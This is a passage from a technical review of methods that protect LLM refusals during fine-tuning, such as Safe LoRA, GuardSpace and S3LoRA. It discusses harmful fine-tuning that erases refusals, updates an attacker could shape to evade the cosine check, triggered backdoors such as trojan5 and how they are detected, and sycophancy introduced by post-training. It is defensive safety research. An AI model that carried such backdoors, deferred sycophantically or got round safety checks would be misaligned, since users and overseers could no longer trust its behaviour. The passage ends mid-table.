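V's top directions might be the wrong place to look, with safety in some other set of directions. To test this more generally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For each update they took the smallest number of output directions that account for a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ hold the k₁ and k₂ directions of two updates, the overlap is

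‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one and 0 if the two are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, V's main output direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the update's is (0.894, 0.447). Their inner product is 0.894, so the overlap is 0.8. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² averages k₁k₂/d, so the expected overlap is max(k₁, k₂)/d, or 0.5 for two lines in a plane.

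Aligning a model and training it on harmful answers change how it responds to harmful requests in opposite ways. If safety had its own subspace, these two updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the update from training on mathematics. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. The mathematics and harmful updates usually overlapped more.

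Part of this could be an artifact, because the mathematics and harmful updates start from the same weights and use the same training recipe, while V comes from a company's much longer and more varied training. This objection applies less to another comparison in the paper. Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-tuned models by training base models on BeaverTails answers labeled as safe, then fine-tuned these on mathematics or on harmful data. The safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one, although both started from the same safety-tuned model. The mathematics run was about five times longer, which may have increased its overlap, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a shared safety subspace.

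*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) gives a reason to expect entanglement. A model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and understanding requests is also what makes it useful. The paper uses a different test, which checks whether safety regions identified from different datasets converge on the same parameters. It too concludes that safety is unlikely to occupy a separable subspace.

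### Overlap between activations

The fourth experiment compared activations instead of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 competition mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, one from BeaverTails and one from ToxiGen, through the aligned models and two fine-tuned versions of each. They recorded the hidden state in every layer at the last generated token, then used the same overlap measure to compare the main directions of each set. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless requests from a refusal dataset gave similar results.

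This measure can miss a clear separation. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and harmful prompts produce (−1, 0) and (−2, 0). Both sets span the same line, so the overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. Linear classifiers find such separations in real models, as Cao and colleagues showed after harmless fine-tuning and Lee and colleagues showed after harmful fine-tuning. A classifier trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B and applied unchanged to the harmfully fine-tuned versions ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 89% of the time.

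So harmful and harmless prompts do differ linearly, and the claim that they share the same broad subspace is weaker than it may sound. However, this difference exists even without safety training. In three base models without such training, a classifier ranked the prompts correctly 91–94% of the time, compared with 95–98% in their aligned versions. A method that preserves activations on harmful prompts may therefore mostly preserve the base model's existing ability to recognize a topic.

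Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can often find a single activation direction whose removal stops a given model from refusing. They argue that a direction that controls refusals in one checkpoint need not be exclusive to safety or survive further training. That seems right, and the methods discussed here need both properties.

### How far the negative result reaches

The study is good evidence against the idea that the strongest output directions of V carry safety and little else. It is less informative about subspaces defined in other ways.

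Its main limitation is that all the weight-space tests compare output directions. SaLoRA also works with outputs, but GuardSpace restricts the inputs that an update can respond to. Mathematics training and harmful training could write to the same output directions in response to different inputs, and the tests would not detect the difference. The activation experiment comes closer, but it compares whole sets of prompts and does not test a null-space projector.

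The safety-tuned models are also a weak reference. Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after the researchers' own safety training, against 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. Because the base and safety-tuned models are both unsafe, the difference between them can't contain much safety, and failing to find a safety subspace in it is only weak evidence against one. However, the study got similar results when it repeated the weight-space analysis on a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another.

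Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. The tests cover only linear subspaces and open models no larger than 7 billion parameters. The weight-space tests include only one useful skill, mathematics, and nearly all the harmful training data comes from one dataset. The tests also used full fine-tuning, whereas most of the methods were designed for LoRA.

### Projection against equal shrinkage

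Lee and colleagues ran a test closer to the published methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 harmful examples, then corrected the update using V, the difference between the aligned and base weights. Their operator is VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is V's largest singular value. It leaves the strongest output direction unchanged and multiplies each of the others by (σᵢ/σ₁)², so it does not depend on the overall size of V, unlike Safe LoRA's faster operator.

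The scale-matched control shrinks each layer's original update to the length of the projected one. In the two-dimensional example, V has singular values of 5 and 0.5, so the operator keeps the first direction and multiplies the second by 0.01. The two results are:

| | First row | Second row | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original update | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 10 |
| Projected | (1.21, −1.21) | (1.59, −1.59) | 8 |
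| Scale-matched control | (1.79, −1.79) | (0.89, −0.89) | 8 |

If projection restores more refusals than the control, direction must matter.

Lee and colleagues used two ordinary training setups. One adapted all seven weight matrices in each block for five passes through the data, and the other adapted only the four attention matrices for three passes. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model refused coherently, as a range over three random seeds. For the original model, this share was 0.92–0.96. As in Safe LoRA, the threshold determines which layers are corrected, and at 1.0 all of them are.

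| Correction | Length of update left | Refusals, all seven matrices | Refusals, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Projection, threshold 0.5 | 28–79% | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00 |
| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 17–31% | 0.52–0.80 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Projection, threshold 1.0 | 8–17% | 0.88–0.96 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Scale-matched control | 8–17% | 0.48–0.78 | 0.28–0.70 |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 0.02–0.36 | 0.02–0.22 |

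Projection beat equal shrinkage in both setups, and the ranges did not overlap. Direction therefore seems to have a real effect, although the size of the advantage is uncertain with only three seeds.

Shrinking the harmful update without changing its direction, as the control did, also raised the refusal rate from zero to between 0.28 and 0.78. In the setup with all seven matrices, the control restored at least half of the original refusal rate. Shrinkage had this much effect because projection leaves only 8–17% of the update's length, or 0.6–3% of its squared size. Without the control, a reader would have credited the whole recovery to V.

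The advantage vanished against attackers who had adapted their training to weight-space repair: projection and equal shrinkage then restored refusals equally well.

The lower threshold of 0.5 restored almost nothing here, which supports the suspicion that Safe LoRA failed on Llama in the CSULoRA tests because those tests used the same threshold.

### What the effect of direction might be

Shrinkage keeps the update in the direction that training found for producing harmful answers, while projection onto V changes that direction. Changing it might help whichever subspace the update is projected onto, so the advantage over shrinkage does not prove that V is the right subspace.

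The random-subspace control does not show whether the subspace is specific to safety, because it left the update at 42–46% of its original length, compared with 8–17% for projection onto the safety subspace. The control's poor refusal rates could be due to that extra length. A better comparison would project the update onto a random subspace and then shrink the result to the same 8–17%.

This also suggests how both studies could be right. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful updates do more damage in V's strongest directions than in random ones, while Lee and colleagues found that they do less damage there than in their original direction. Both findings can hold if, for a given length, the original direction is the most harmful, V's strongest directions come next and random directions are the least harmful. Projection onto V would then work because it breaks up the harmful update, and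 a random subspace might do even better at the same length. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including the models, the amount of harmful data and the use of LoRA.

Lee and colleagues' projection test also can't show whether the 8–17% of an update that remains after projection would be enough to keep a useful skill, because the updates came from purely harmful data.

The refusal measure is also somewhat strict. Across the whole study, the refusal patterns and Llama Guard gave different results for 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of those cases, Llama Guard rated the answer safe even though it contained no recognized refusal. Some models in the table may therefore be safer than their refusal rates suggest.

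The same paper also tested whether freezing part of the network preserves refusals. Lee and colleagues found the depth at which copying in the original model's activations restored refusals, which was roughly the middle of the network on Llama-3.1-8B. They froze every layer up to that point and repeated the harmful training. Refusals still fell to 0.00–0.01 after 100 harmful examples, because the remaining layers learned to produce the harmful answers. When only 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, freezing kept refusals at 0.74–0.92 and the model still learned its task. Finding where refusals can be restored therefore doesn't identify everything that must stay fixed to preserve them, but freezing the layers up to that point can help when a few harmful examples get into the training data by accident.

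### Safety training in nearly perpendicular directions

Some researchers have reported evidence for separation. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three already aligned models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no general-purpose data in the mix:

| Training | Jailbreak success | Competition mathematics | General knowledge |
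|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

LoRA removed nearly all the successful jailbreaks and hardly affected the other scores. The knowledge score after full fine-tuning probably reflects refusals to answer more than lost knowledge, since Mou and colleagues saw fully fine-tuned models refuse many harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, LoRA did reduce ability somewhat, lowering the knowledge score from 56.8% to 53.4%.

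To explain the result, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of the safety update with those of the original weights. The largest inner product between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the model's existing abilities.

Random directions would also give values below 0.1. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The comparison involves 64 inner products for each matrix, and a model of this kind has 224 matrices. If the directions were purely random, the largest value in the whole model would be about 0.06. The LoRA update therefore seems to be about as perpendicular to the original weights as a random update would be, and the results that need explaining are the high values for full fine-tuning.

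The comparison with other subjects is more persuasive because it applies the same measure to LoRA updates trained in the same way. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on finance or programming instead of refusals, the update was closer to the original weights' main directions and harmed general abilities more. This could mean that safety is unusually separate, or that refusing is a simple, uniform response that a model can learn without changing much else.

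Neither reading contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared the output directions of two updates, whereas Mou and colleagues compared an update's input directions with the original weights. A safety update can leave existing mathematical ability intact and still share directions with the changes that later mathematics training makes. Only this overlap with later training matters for protection during fine-tuning.

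Developers can also impose a separation rather than look for an existing one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes gradients on small datasets for abilities such as reasoning and coding, treats the span of these gradients as a general-capability subspace, and keeps safety updates perpendicular to it. If this works, it shows that a model can learn safety in directions that avoid those gradients, but not that it does so in ordinary alignment.

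### Gradients that conflict

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the developers of GuardSpace, presents the most direct challenge. It reports that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that gradients for useful tasks spread over many more directions, and that the two kinds of gradient are often negatively correlated. A single example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. The paper's method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety subspace. SPF recovered nearly all of the original safety, including after adversarial fine-tuning, and kept the models' performance on the new tasks.

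In *Safety at One Shot*, a companion paper by largely the same group, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models by training them on one refusal, which an algorithm selected from 256 candidates. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.5% of harmful requests, and training on the single refusal reduced this to zero. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate fell from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below the 12.1% before any fine-tuning. When the harmful examples were mixed into a database-query task, the repair again reduced Llama's rate to zero and lowered its task score only from 97.3 to 97.1.

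These are strong results, and they suggest that a small, well-aimed change can restore refusals without erasing a new skill. The low rank of the safety gradient is weaker evidence for a safety subspace, partly because of how gradients work. In each weight matrix, a training example contributes

∇W = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ

where xₜ is the input at token t and δₜ measures how the loss depends on the output there. Each term has rank one, so the gradient from a 40-token example has a rank of at most 40, even in a layer 4,096 wide. Refusals also tend to be short and to resemble one another. A comparison with mathematics or programming is informative only if the texts are similar in length and variety, and even then the low rank may describe the wording of refusals more than safety in general.

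The negative correlation fits the picture of entanglement. Perpendicular gradients have a correlation of zero. If safety and task gradients are partly opposed, they have components along the same axes, as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect. The sign of the correlation also shows whether the gradients are aligned or opposed overall, which retained energy and subspace overlap do not measure.

A method can use the sign of the inner product to decide when to change a step. Suppose the step that would most improve safety points along (1, 0), and one batch of task data asks for the step (−1, 2). The inner product is negative, so the method removes the conflicting part and takes the step (0, 2). If the next batch asks for (1, 2), there is no conflict, so the method takes the full step. Projection out of the safety subspace would remove the first coordinate both times. *SafeGrad* (2025) had already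 proposed resolving conflicts between safety and task gradients in this general way, under the name gradient surgery. Such methods need a reliable safety direction, but useful learning can also move along it.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and safety updates do not overlap strongly, although Jiawen Zhang and colleagues found that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to harmful gradients, which would suggest a strong overlap. The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different kinds of safety training. A gradient that makes a refusal more likely will almost certainly oppose one that makes compliance with a similar request more likely. But V reflects the whole alignment process, most of it unrelated to refusals, and even the safety-tuned models learned from many kinds of safe answers.

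### From single steps to finished updates

A gradient also describes only one moment in training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that a fine-tuning run can start perpendicular to the safety directions and still drift into them. The gradient changes as the weights move, and curvature in the task's loss can turn it towards directions that refusals depend on.

A simple version of the mathematics shows how this could happen. If the first step has no component along a safety direction but the gradient turns towards it at a steady rate a, then after time t the weights have moved about ½at² along that direction. If the loss of alignment grows with the square of this movement, with sharpness κ, it is

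½κ(½at²)² = κa²t⁴/8

The paper's main result is that alignment loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the length of training would multiply it by sixteen. This growth would explain how safety and task gradients could look separate at the start of a run while the finished updates overlap.

The law can only describe the early part of training. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness tended to rise during the first one or two passes through harmless data and then fall. The paper also overgeneralizes when it lists null-space projections among the defenses that protect only the start of training. GuardSpace's projector acts throughout training, so drift in the weights can't make the update respond to inputs that the projector sends to zero. A method that computes a safety direction once and applies it to the gradients is more exposed to this drift,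 unless it recomputes the direction as the weights change.

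## Qwen-2 and other weak or misaligned references

Every method so far uses a released chat or instruct model as its safety reference, but these models are not equally safe. Djuhera and colleagues found that untuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers more than three times as often as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they tried a safer reference for Qwen-2.

### The Qwen-2 experiment

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful prompts paired with safe responses, using LoRA on the query and value matrices. The model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.2% to 6.8% on one set of prompts and from 11.5% to 3.3% on another, HexPhi. Adding more examples did not consistently help. With 2,500 examples, the rates were 9.2% and 6.9%.

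They then built Safe LoRA's operator for Qwen-2 twice, once with the base model and once with the safety-tuned model. They found that most of the projections were identical and suggest that the choice of model mainly changes the scale of the threshold τ. They do not report the cosines, the number of layers that differed or the safety of the corrected models.

In a later version of the paper, they add that an off-the-shelf instruct model is "not sufficient", without saying for what. They probably don't mean that Qwen-2-7B-Instruct is unsuitable for computing V. The first construction presumably subtracts the base weights from that model, and it gave nearly the same projections as the safer reference. In later experiments on telecom questions, they also computed V from the ordinary instruct and base checkpoints for Qwen-2 and the other models.

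The remark makes more sense if it refers to the blend, for which SafeMERGE needs a second, safer model. If the instruct model were used instead, ΔW_safe would be zero, so blending would only shrink the fine-tuning update and move the result back towards a model that gives unsafe answers 18% of the time.

The small change in the projections is not surprising. V already contains everything that changed between the base and instruct models, and the safety tuning adds an update of rank 8 at most. Unless that update is large, VVᵀ stays almost the same. In the earlier example with V = diag(2, 1), raising the smaller entry from 1 to 1.1 moves the cosine only from 0.943 to 0.951.

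Five hundred examples removed more than 60% of Qwen-2's unsafe answers but had little effect on the projections. The geometry of V therefore seems to be a poor indicator of how safe the reference model is.

### Repairs that return to the reference

The reference's safety affects the final result much more. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks: school mathematics, biomedical questions and three sets of telecom questions. The table gives the range in the percentage of unsafe answers across the tasks. RESTA-Instruct is a baseline that merges all the fine-tuned weights with the instruct model's.

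| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | RESTA-Instruct | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 12.3–36.7 | 7.5–10.7 | 6.4–9.5 | 5.9–8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 17.5–28.3 | 11.0–16.7 | 10.8–14.2 | 8.2–9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 20.2–29.7 | 17.1–19.7 | 14.9–17.7 | 10.1–11.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3–34.5 | 18.3–22.3 | 16.8–18.4 | 8.2–12.6 |

Safe LoRA did not bring either Qwen model below its untuned rate on any task. RESTA-Instruct brought Qwen-2 to within 1.4 points of its untuned rate every time. Both methods move the weights back towards the instruct model, so they can't be expected to make a fine-tuned model much safer than the instruct model.

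SafeMERGE left the three less safe models safer than they were before fine-tuning on every task, but never did so for Llama-2. The safety examples probably explain the improvement, since SafeInstruct, which uses such examples without V, also brought Qwen-2 below 18.2% on all five tasks, to between 12.5% and 15.7%.

Djuhera and colleagues make a similar point about RESTA-Instruct, which assumes that instruct models are safe, and name Mistral-7B-Instruct as a counterexample. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, this model still complied with half of the harmful requests after Safe LoRA had corrected every layer.

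A developer with a weak reference could also safety-tune the model first and then fine-tune it on the new task. The starting weights and the reference would then both be safer. Djuhera and colleagues do not use this as a baseline, so it is unclear whether blending afterwards works better.

### Why Llama-3 needed more corrected layers

For the contaminated dialogue task, Hsu and colleagues corrected about 35% of the layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 11% (7 of 64) in Llama-2. They thought a weak reference was the problem here too, because Llama-3 is less strongly aligned, which makes V less effective.

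Their measurements only partly support this. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 had a higher attack success rate (6.36%) than Llama-2 (3.03%). But Gemma had the lowest rate of the three (2.12%) and was the least safe after correction.

Llama-3's refusals were also harder to remove. When fine-tuning on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher for Llama-3 than for Llama-2, because Llama-3 kept its alignment at the lower rate. On Alpaca, with a suitable learning rate, Llama-3's attack success rose by only about 3%, while Llama-2's reached 86.67%. If strong alignment means refusals that survive fine-tuning, Llama-3 was better aligned than Llama-2.

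The number of corrected layers also depends on choices unrelated to the reference. Hsu and colleagues chose it to balance safety and summary quality, and they trained the two models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes. In SafeMERGE, the best thresholds selected 28 layers for Llama-2 and 29 for Llama-3.1, although untuned Llama-3.1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as untuned Llama-2. A developer therefore can't infer much about a reference's alignment from the number of layers that need correcting.

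### Replacing the base model

V also depends on the unaligned model in the subtraction. Hsu and colleagues replaced the base model with a version of the aligned model fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, then used the resulting V to correct updates from purely harmful training. In all 11 categories of harmful request, the harmfulness scores were very close to those with the ordinary V. They conclude that developers can simply use the official base model.

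This test was unlikely to reveal a difference. In their main experiment on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues corrected every layer, and the faster operator nearly deletes an update for almost any realistic V. Using the harmfully tuned model probably makes V even smaller, because a short fine-tuning run changes the weights less than all of chat training does. The operator would then delete even more of the update. Either way, the result would be roughly the original Llama-2-7B-Chat.

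The contaminated dialogue task would be a better test because there the cosines determine which layers to correct. The swap might even be harmful there. V would point from the harmfully tuned model to the aligned one, while a user's harmful examples would push the weights roughly the other way, along −V, and the cosine test can't detect that this direction is wrong.

### The operator is the same for V and −V

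Reversing the subtraction, so that V becomes −V, does not change Safe LoRA's faster operator:

(−V)(−V)ᵀ / ‖−V‖_F = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Swapping the aligned and base checkpoints when computing V only changes its sign, which leaves the operator, the cosines and the corrections the same. This also holds for AsFT, which uses the same operator, and for CSULoRA, because V and −V have the same singular subspaces. None of these constructions contains information about which of the two models is the safe one. That information enters only through the weights from which fine-tuning starts.

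This is why the update −V, which undoes alignment, had such a high cosine in the earlier toy layer with V = diag(2, 1). The calculation is an original illustration and does not come from the Safe LoRA paper. The operator gives

C(−V) = −VVᵀV / ‖V‖_F = −diag(8, 1) / √5

The factor 1/√5 does not affect the cosine, which is

(2·8 + 1·1) / (√(2² + 1²) · √(8² + 1²)) = 17 / √(5·65) ≈ 0.94

At a threshold of 0.35, the script would therefore leave this update unchanged.

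A real layer has thousands of singular values, and the result depends on how unequal they are. In general, the cosine for −V is

Σσᵢ⁴ / √(Σσᵢ² · Σσᵢ⁶)

With one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 1, the cosine is about 0.33, so a test with a threshold of 0.35 would barely detect the update. But a LoRA update's rank is too low to reverse all of V. If it reverses only V's strongest direction, the operator rescales the update without changing its direction, and the cosine is exactly 1 whatever the other singular values are.

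Ordinary harmful fine-tuning does not seem to move the weights this way. When Yang and colleagues computed V from chat and base models, harmful updates were almost perpendicular to it. The problem is more serious if an attacker knows the method, or if the unaligned model is a harmfully tuned copy of the aligned one. A developer could also compute the cosine between the update and V itself, which would be −1 in the toy case. But the sign of that cosine would probably be mostly noise for updates nearly perpendicular to V.

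### What else V contains

*Chat Vector* (2023) gives an idea of how much of V comes from instruction tuning rather than safety training. It adds the difference between chat and base weights to versions of Llama-2 that were further pre-trained in Chinese. GPT-4 graded the resulting models about as good at following instructions as models fine-tuned to do so.

V also contains more specific behaviors. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) analyzed V's strongest output directions in instruct versions of OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It identified training priorities including mathematical problem solving, Chinese ideological content, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A method that gives more weight to V's strongest directions may therefore favor these behaviors as much as refusals.

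Some of the habits are faults, such as sycophancy, the tendency to drop a correct answer because the user suggests that it is wrong. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how firmly each model held its answer and whether it changed the answer after an objection.

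When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model did, even on questions where the two were equally certain. The model families tested include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which Djuhera and colleagues also used, so the V they computed for these models presumably includes whatever change causes this behavior.

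Some forms of sycophancy exist before that training. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to a wrong claim in the prompt, and more so when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. Post-training changes how strongly models defer, but the deference does not originate in V.

How a constraint preserves a fault depends on the method. Suppose a model tends to back down from correct answers, and a company fine-tunes it on conversations in which the assistant politely stands by them. The update should reduce this tendency. Safe LoRA would undo most of the improvement in each layer it corrects. A penalty on the size of the update, which is roughly what AsFT applies, would make the improvement harder to learn.

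GuardSpace would interfere less in this example, because it keeps the model's responses fixed only for inputs like those in its sample of harmful prompts. But if the model also gives in when a user objects to a refusal, and the sample contains such exchanges, GuardSpace would help preserve that behavior. No one seems to have published measurements of sycophancy before and after any of these corrections, so the size of the effect is unknown.

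### References with gaps in coverage

A reference model can be very safe on the usual tests but fail on requests that its developers neglected, such as those in other languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that models' safety is inconsistent across languages. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in another language, an English benchmark will not reveal the problem.

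For methods based on V, such a gap means that the training behind V included little or nothing about refusing those requests. Restoring the aligned weights also restores the gap. Methods based on prompts can have a second gap, in the sample of prompts. The reference may refuse harmful requests in both languages, but if the sample is entirely in English, nothing directly protects the refusals in the other language.

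*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the sample. It concerns guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. The method runs labeled prompts through the original guard model, records the last-token activations and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. It gives this difference extra weight, then keeps the strongest directions as the safety subspace. It computes the subspace once, before fine-tuning, and holds it fixed.

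If the harmful examples were mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the difference between the averages would partly reflect the topic. The labels also come from the dataset rather than the model, so the harmful average includes requests that the model misclassifies as harmless. Preserving the subspace would not correct those mistakes.

Peng and colleagues use only harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses, so their constraint does not deliberately preserve compliance with harmful requests. But this filter also removes the requests on which the aligned model is weakest, and the constraint adds no protection for them.

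The closest direct evidence comes from the GuardSpace tests, in which sampling too few prompts led to many more harmful answers. These tests examined gaps in the sample, not in the reference model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses nearly all plain harmful requests. Testing the effect of gaps in the reference would require a model that reliably refuses some categories of request but not others, with results for each category.

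### References with hidden behavior

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, so it is harder to notice than a gap. One of the models Zhong and Raghunathan studied, trojan5, normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the trigger is present. Its makers poisoned the human-feedback stage of its training, which usually teaches refusals. It could look like a good reference on any ordinary safety test.

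Zhong and Raghunathan found the backdoor in V. In one attention matrix of trojan5, the twelfth-strongest output direction clearly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. They then monitored the 20 strongest directions in each of two matrices per layer. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, this flagged 93–100% of answers to triggered prompts and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

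A safety subspace built from V's strongest directions could therefore include the backdoor. This is uncertain for Safe LoRA in its usual form, which edits the query and value matrices, because Zhong and Raghunathan instead examined the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers.

Methods based on activations are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the developer doesn't know the trigger and can't include it in the sample. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to trojan5's activations, triggered prompts stood out when the data contained 313 of them but not when it contained only 10.

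Such a method might even preserve the backdoor. A triggered prompt is mostly an ordinary harmful request, so many of its activations may lie in directions that the sample covers. GuardSpace's projector would stop the update from changing the model's response along those directions, even when the change would have weakened the backdoor.

No one seems to have published an experiment that uses a constraint of this kind built from a backdoored reference, so it is unclear whether the constraint would help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model such as trojan5 on harmless data, with and without each constraint, and comparing how often it complies when the trigger is present.

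## S3LoRA and weight translation: repair without a reference pair

Methods that use V need both the aligned model and its base. SaLoRA and GuardSpace need only the aligned model and some prompts, but they have to run during training. Many people don't have both models or can't apply a method during training.

| What the user has | Methods the user can't apply | Methods the user can apply | Who could apply the rest |
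|---|---|---|---|
| An aligned model without its base | Safe LoRA, AsFT, SafeMERGE, SPLoRA, CSULoRA | SaLoRA, GuardSpace, CWAC | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | All of them | None | The provider |
| A finished adapter and the model it modifies | AsFT, SaLoRA, GuardSpace, CWAC | Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, SPLoRA and CSULoRA, if both versions of the model are public | The adapter's publisher |

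OpenAI's *gpt-oss* release belongs in the first row because it includes two open-weight reasoning models but no base version. The second row covers customers like Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights. Such customers can only change the training data.

The third row concerns adapters, the small files that hold a LoRA update. People share them on public sites, usually without the training data. The hardest case is an adapter trained on a base model. The base model never refused anything, so even deleting the adapter would not make the model safe.

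*S³LoRA* (Ao and Rumchurn, 2025) gives further examples of missing reference pairs, though not all of them are apt. GPT-2 and GPT-J exist only as base models, so they have no refusals to protect. A better example is LLaVA-Med, which was fine-tuned from LLaVA, itself fine-tuned from a Llama model. Anyone can compute V for the original Llama pair, but that V leaves out whatever the intermediate training changed.

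### Recovering or replacing the base model

A developer who has only the aligned model can make an unaligned counterpart by training a copy on harmful answers, as Hsu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did. *SafeGene* (2026) also compares an aligned model with a degraded one, and stores the result as a reusable safety adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success was 33.8% with this adapter, compared with 40.6% for Safe LoRA, 37.8% for SafeMERGE and 36.8% for SaLoRA, all three at their default settings. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) extracts a single safety direction from the instruct model and stores it as a rank-one adapter that a developer can load or remove.

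A model that merely behaves like a base model is a poor substitute for the original base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes how researcher Jack Morris used LoRA to make gpt-oss-20b continue text like a base model. Morris said that this did not recover the base weights. Subtracting the new weights from OpenAI's would only give Morris's own LoRA update with its sign reversed, which would not show how OpenAI aligned the model.

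Sometimes the actual weights are recoverable. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start from several models that people made by fine-tuning one original with LoRA and merging the updates into the weights. Each merged matrix is then the same unknown matrix W plus a different low-rank update. The procedure works one layer at a time:

1. Take the average of the merged matrices as a first estimate of W.
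2. Subtract the estimate from each merged matrix and keep only the strongest r singular components of the result, where r is the LoRA rank. This estimates each update.
3. Subtract each estimated update from its merged matrix, average the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeat.

For Mistral-7B, this method recovered the original weights almost exactly from 12 models with ordinary fine-tuning, or from 8 with preference training. Five models were enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The models must all be fine-tuned from the same original, although the method can detect one that wasn't because its difference from the others is not low-rank. The method does not cover full fine-tuning.

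These conditions limit the procedure's use for safety repair. It recovers the model that the LoRA training started from. If that was a chat model, recovering it would help only someone who had lost the aligned reference. Recovering a base model requires several aligned versions of it made with LoRA, and Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family released that way. They also present the method as an attack, because it can undo safety training.

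### S3LoRA: scoring layers from the adapter alone

S3LoRA avoids the need for a reference by looking only at the shape of the update. Ao, who also developed SPLoRA, again deletes the updates in some layers, but Ao and Rumchurn choose the layers without V:

1. Scale the rows of ΔW to length one, then the columns, so that a few large entries can't dominate.
2. Use the main singular directions of the scaled matrices to build a low-rank approximation of ΔW, and compute its singular values.
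3. Multiply all the singular values by the average row length and the average column length of ΔW.
4. Divide the largest singular value by the sum of those retained. This is the layer's spectral sharpness index.
5. Set ΔW to zero in the ten layers with the highest index.

In the tests on Llama-2-7B, LoRA adapted four attention matrices in each of 32 blocks, so ten layers are about 8% of the total.

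An update with singular values 5 and 0.5 has an index of 5/5.5, or 0.91, and so does one with values 0.05 and 0.005. The method can therefore remove a tiny update and keep a large one that spreads over more directions. The index is also the same for ΔW and −ΔW, so an update that makes a model refuse gets the same score as one that exactly cancels it.

The third step is meant to restore information about size, but it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so it cancels except for the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Ao and Rumchurn report 1.23% attack success with their full decomposition and 1.56% with the earlier one, which lacks this step. The two should select nearly the same layers, so the gap may be mostly noise.

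The table below gives the main results. Each cell lists the attack success rate in percent, measured by checking responses for refusal phrases, followed by GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1 to 5.

| Training data and model | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SPLoRA | S3LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
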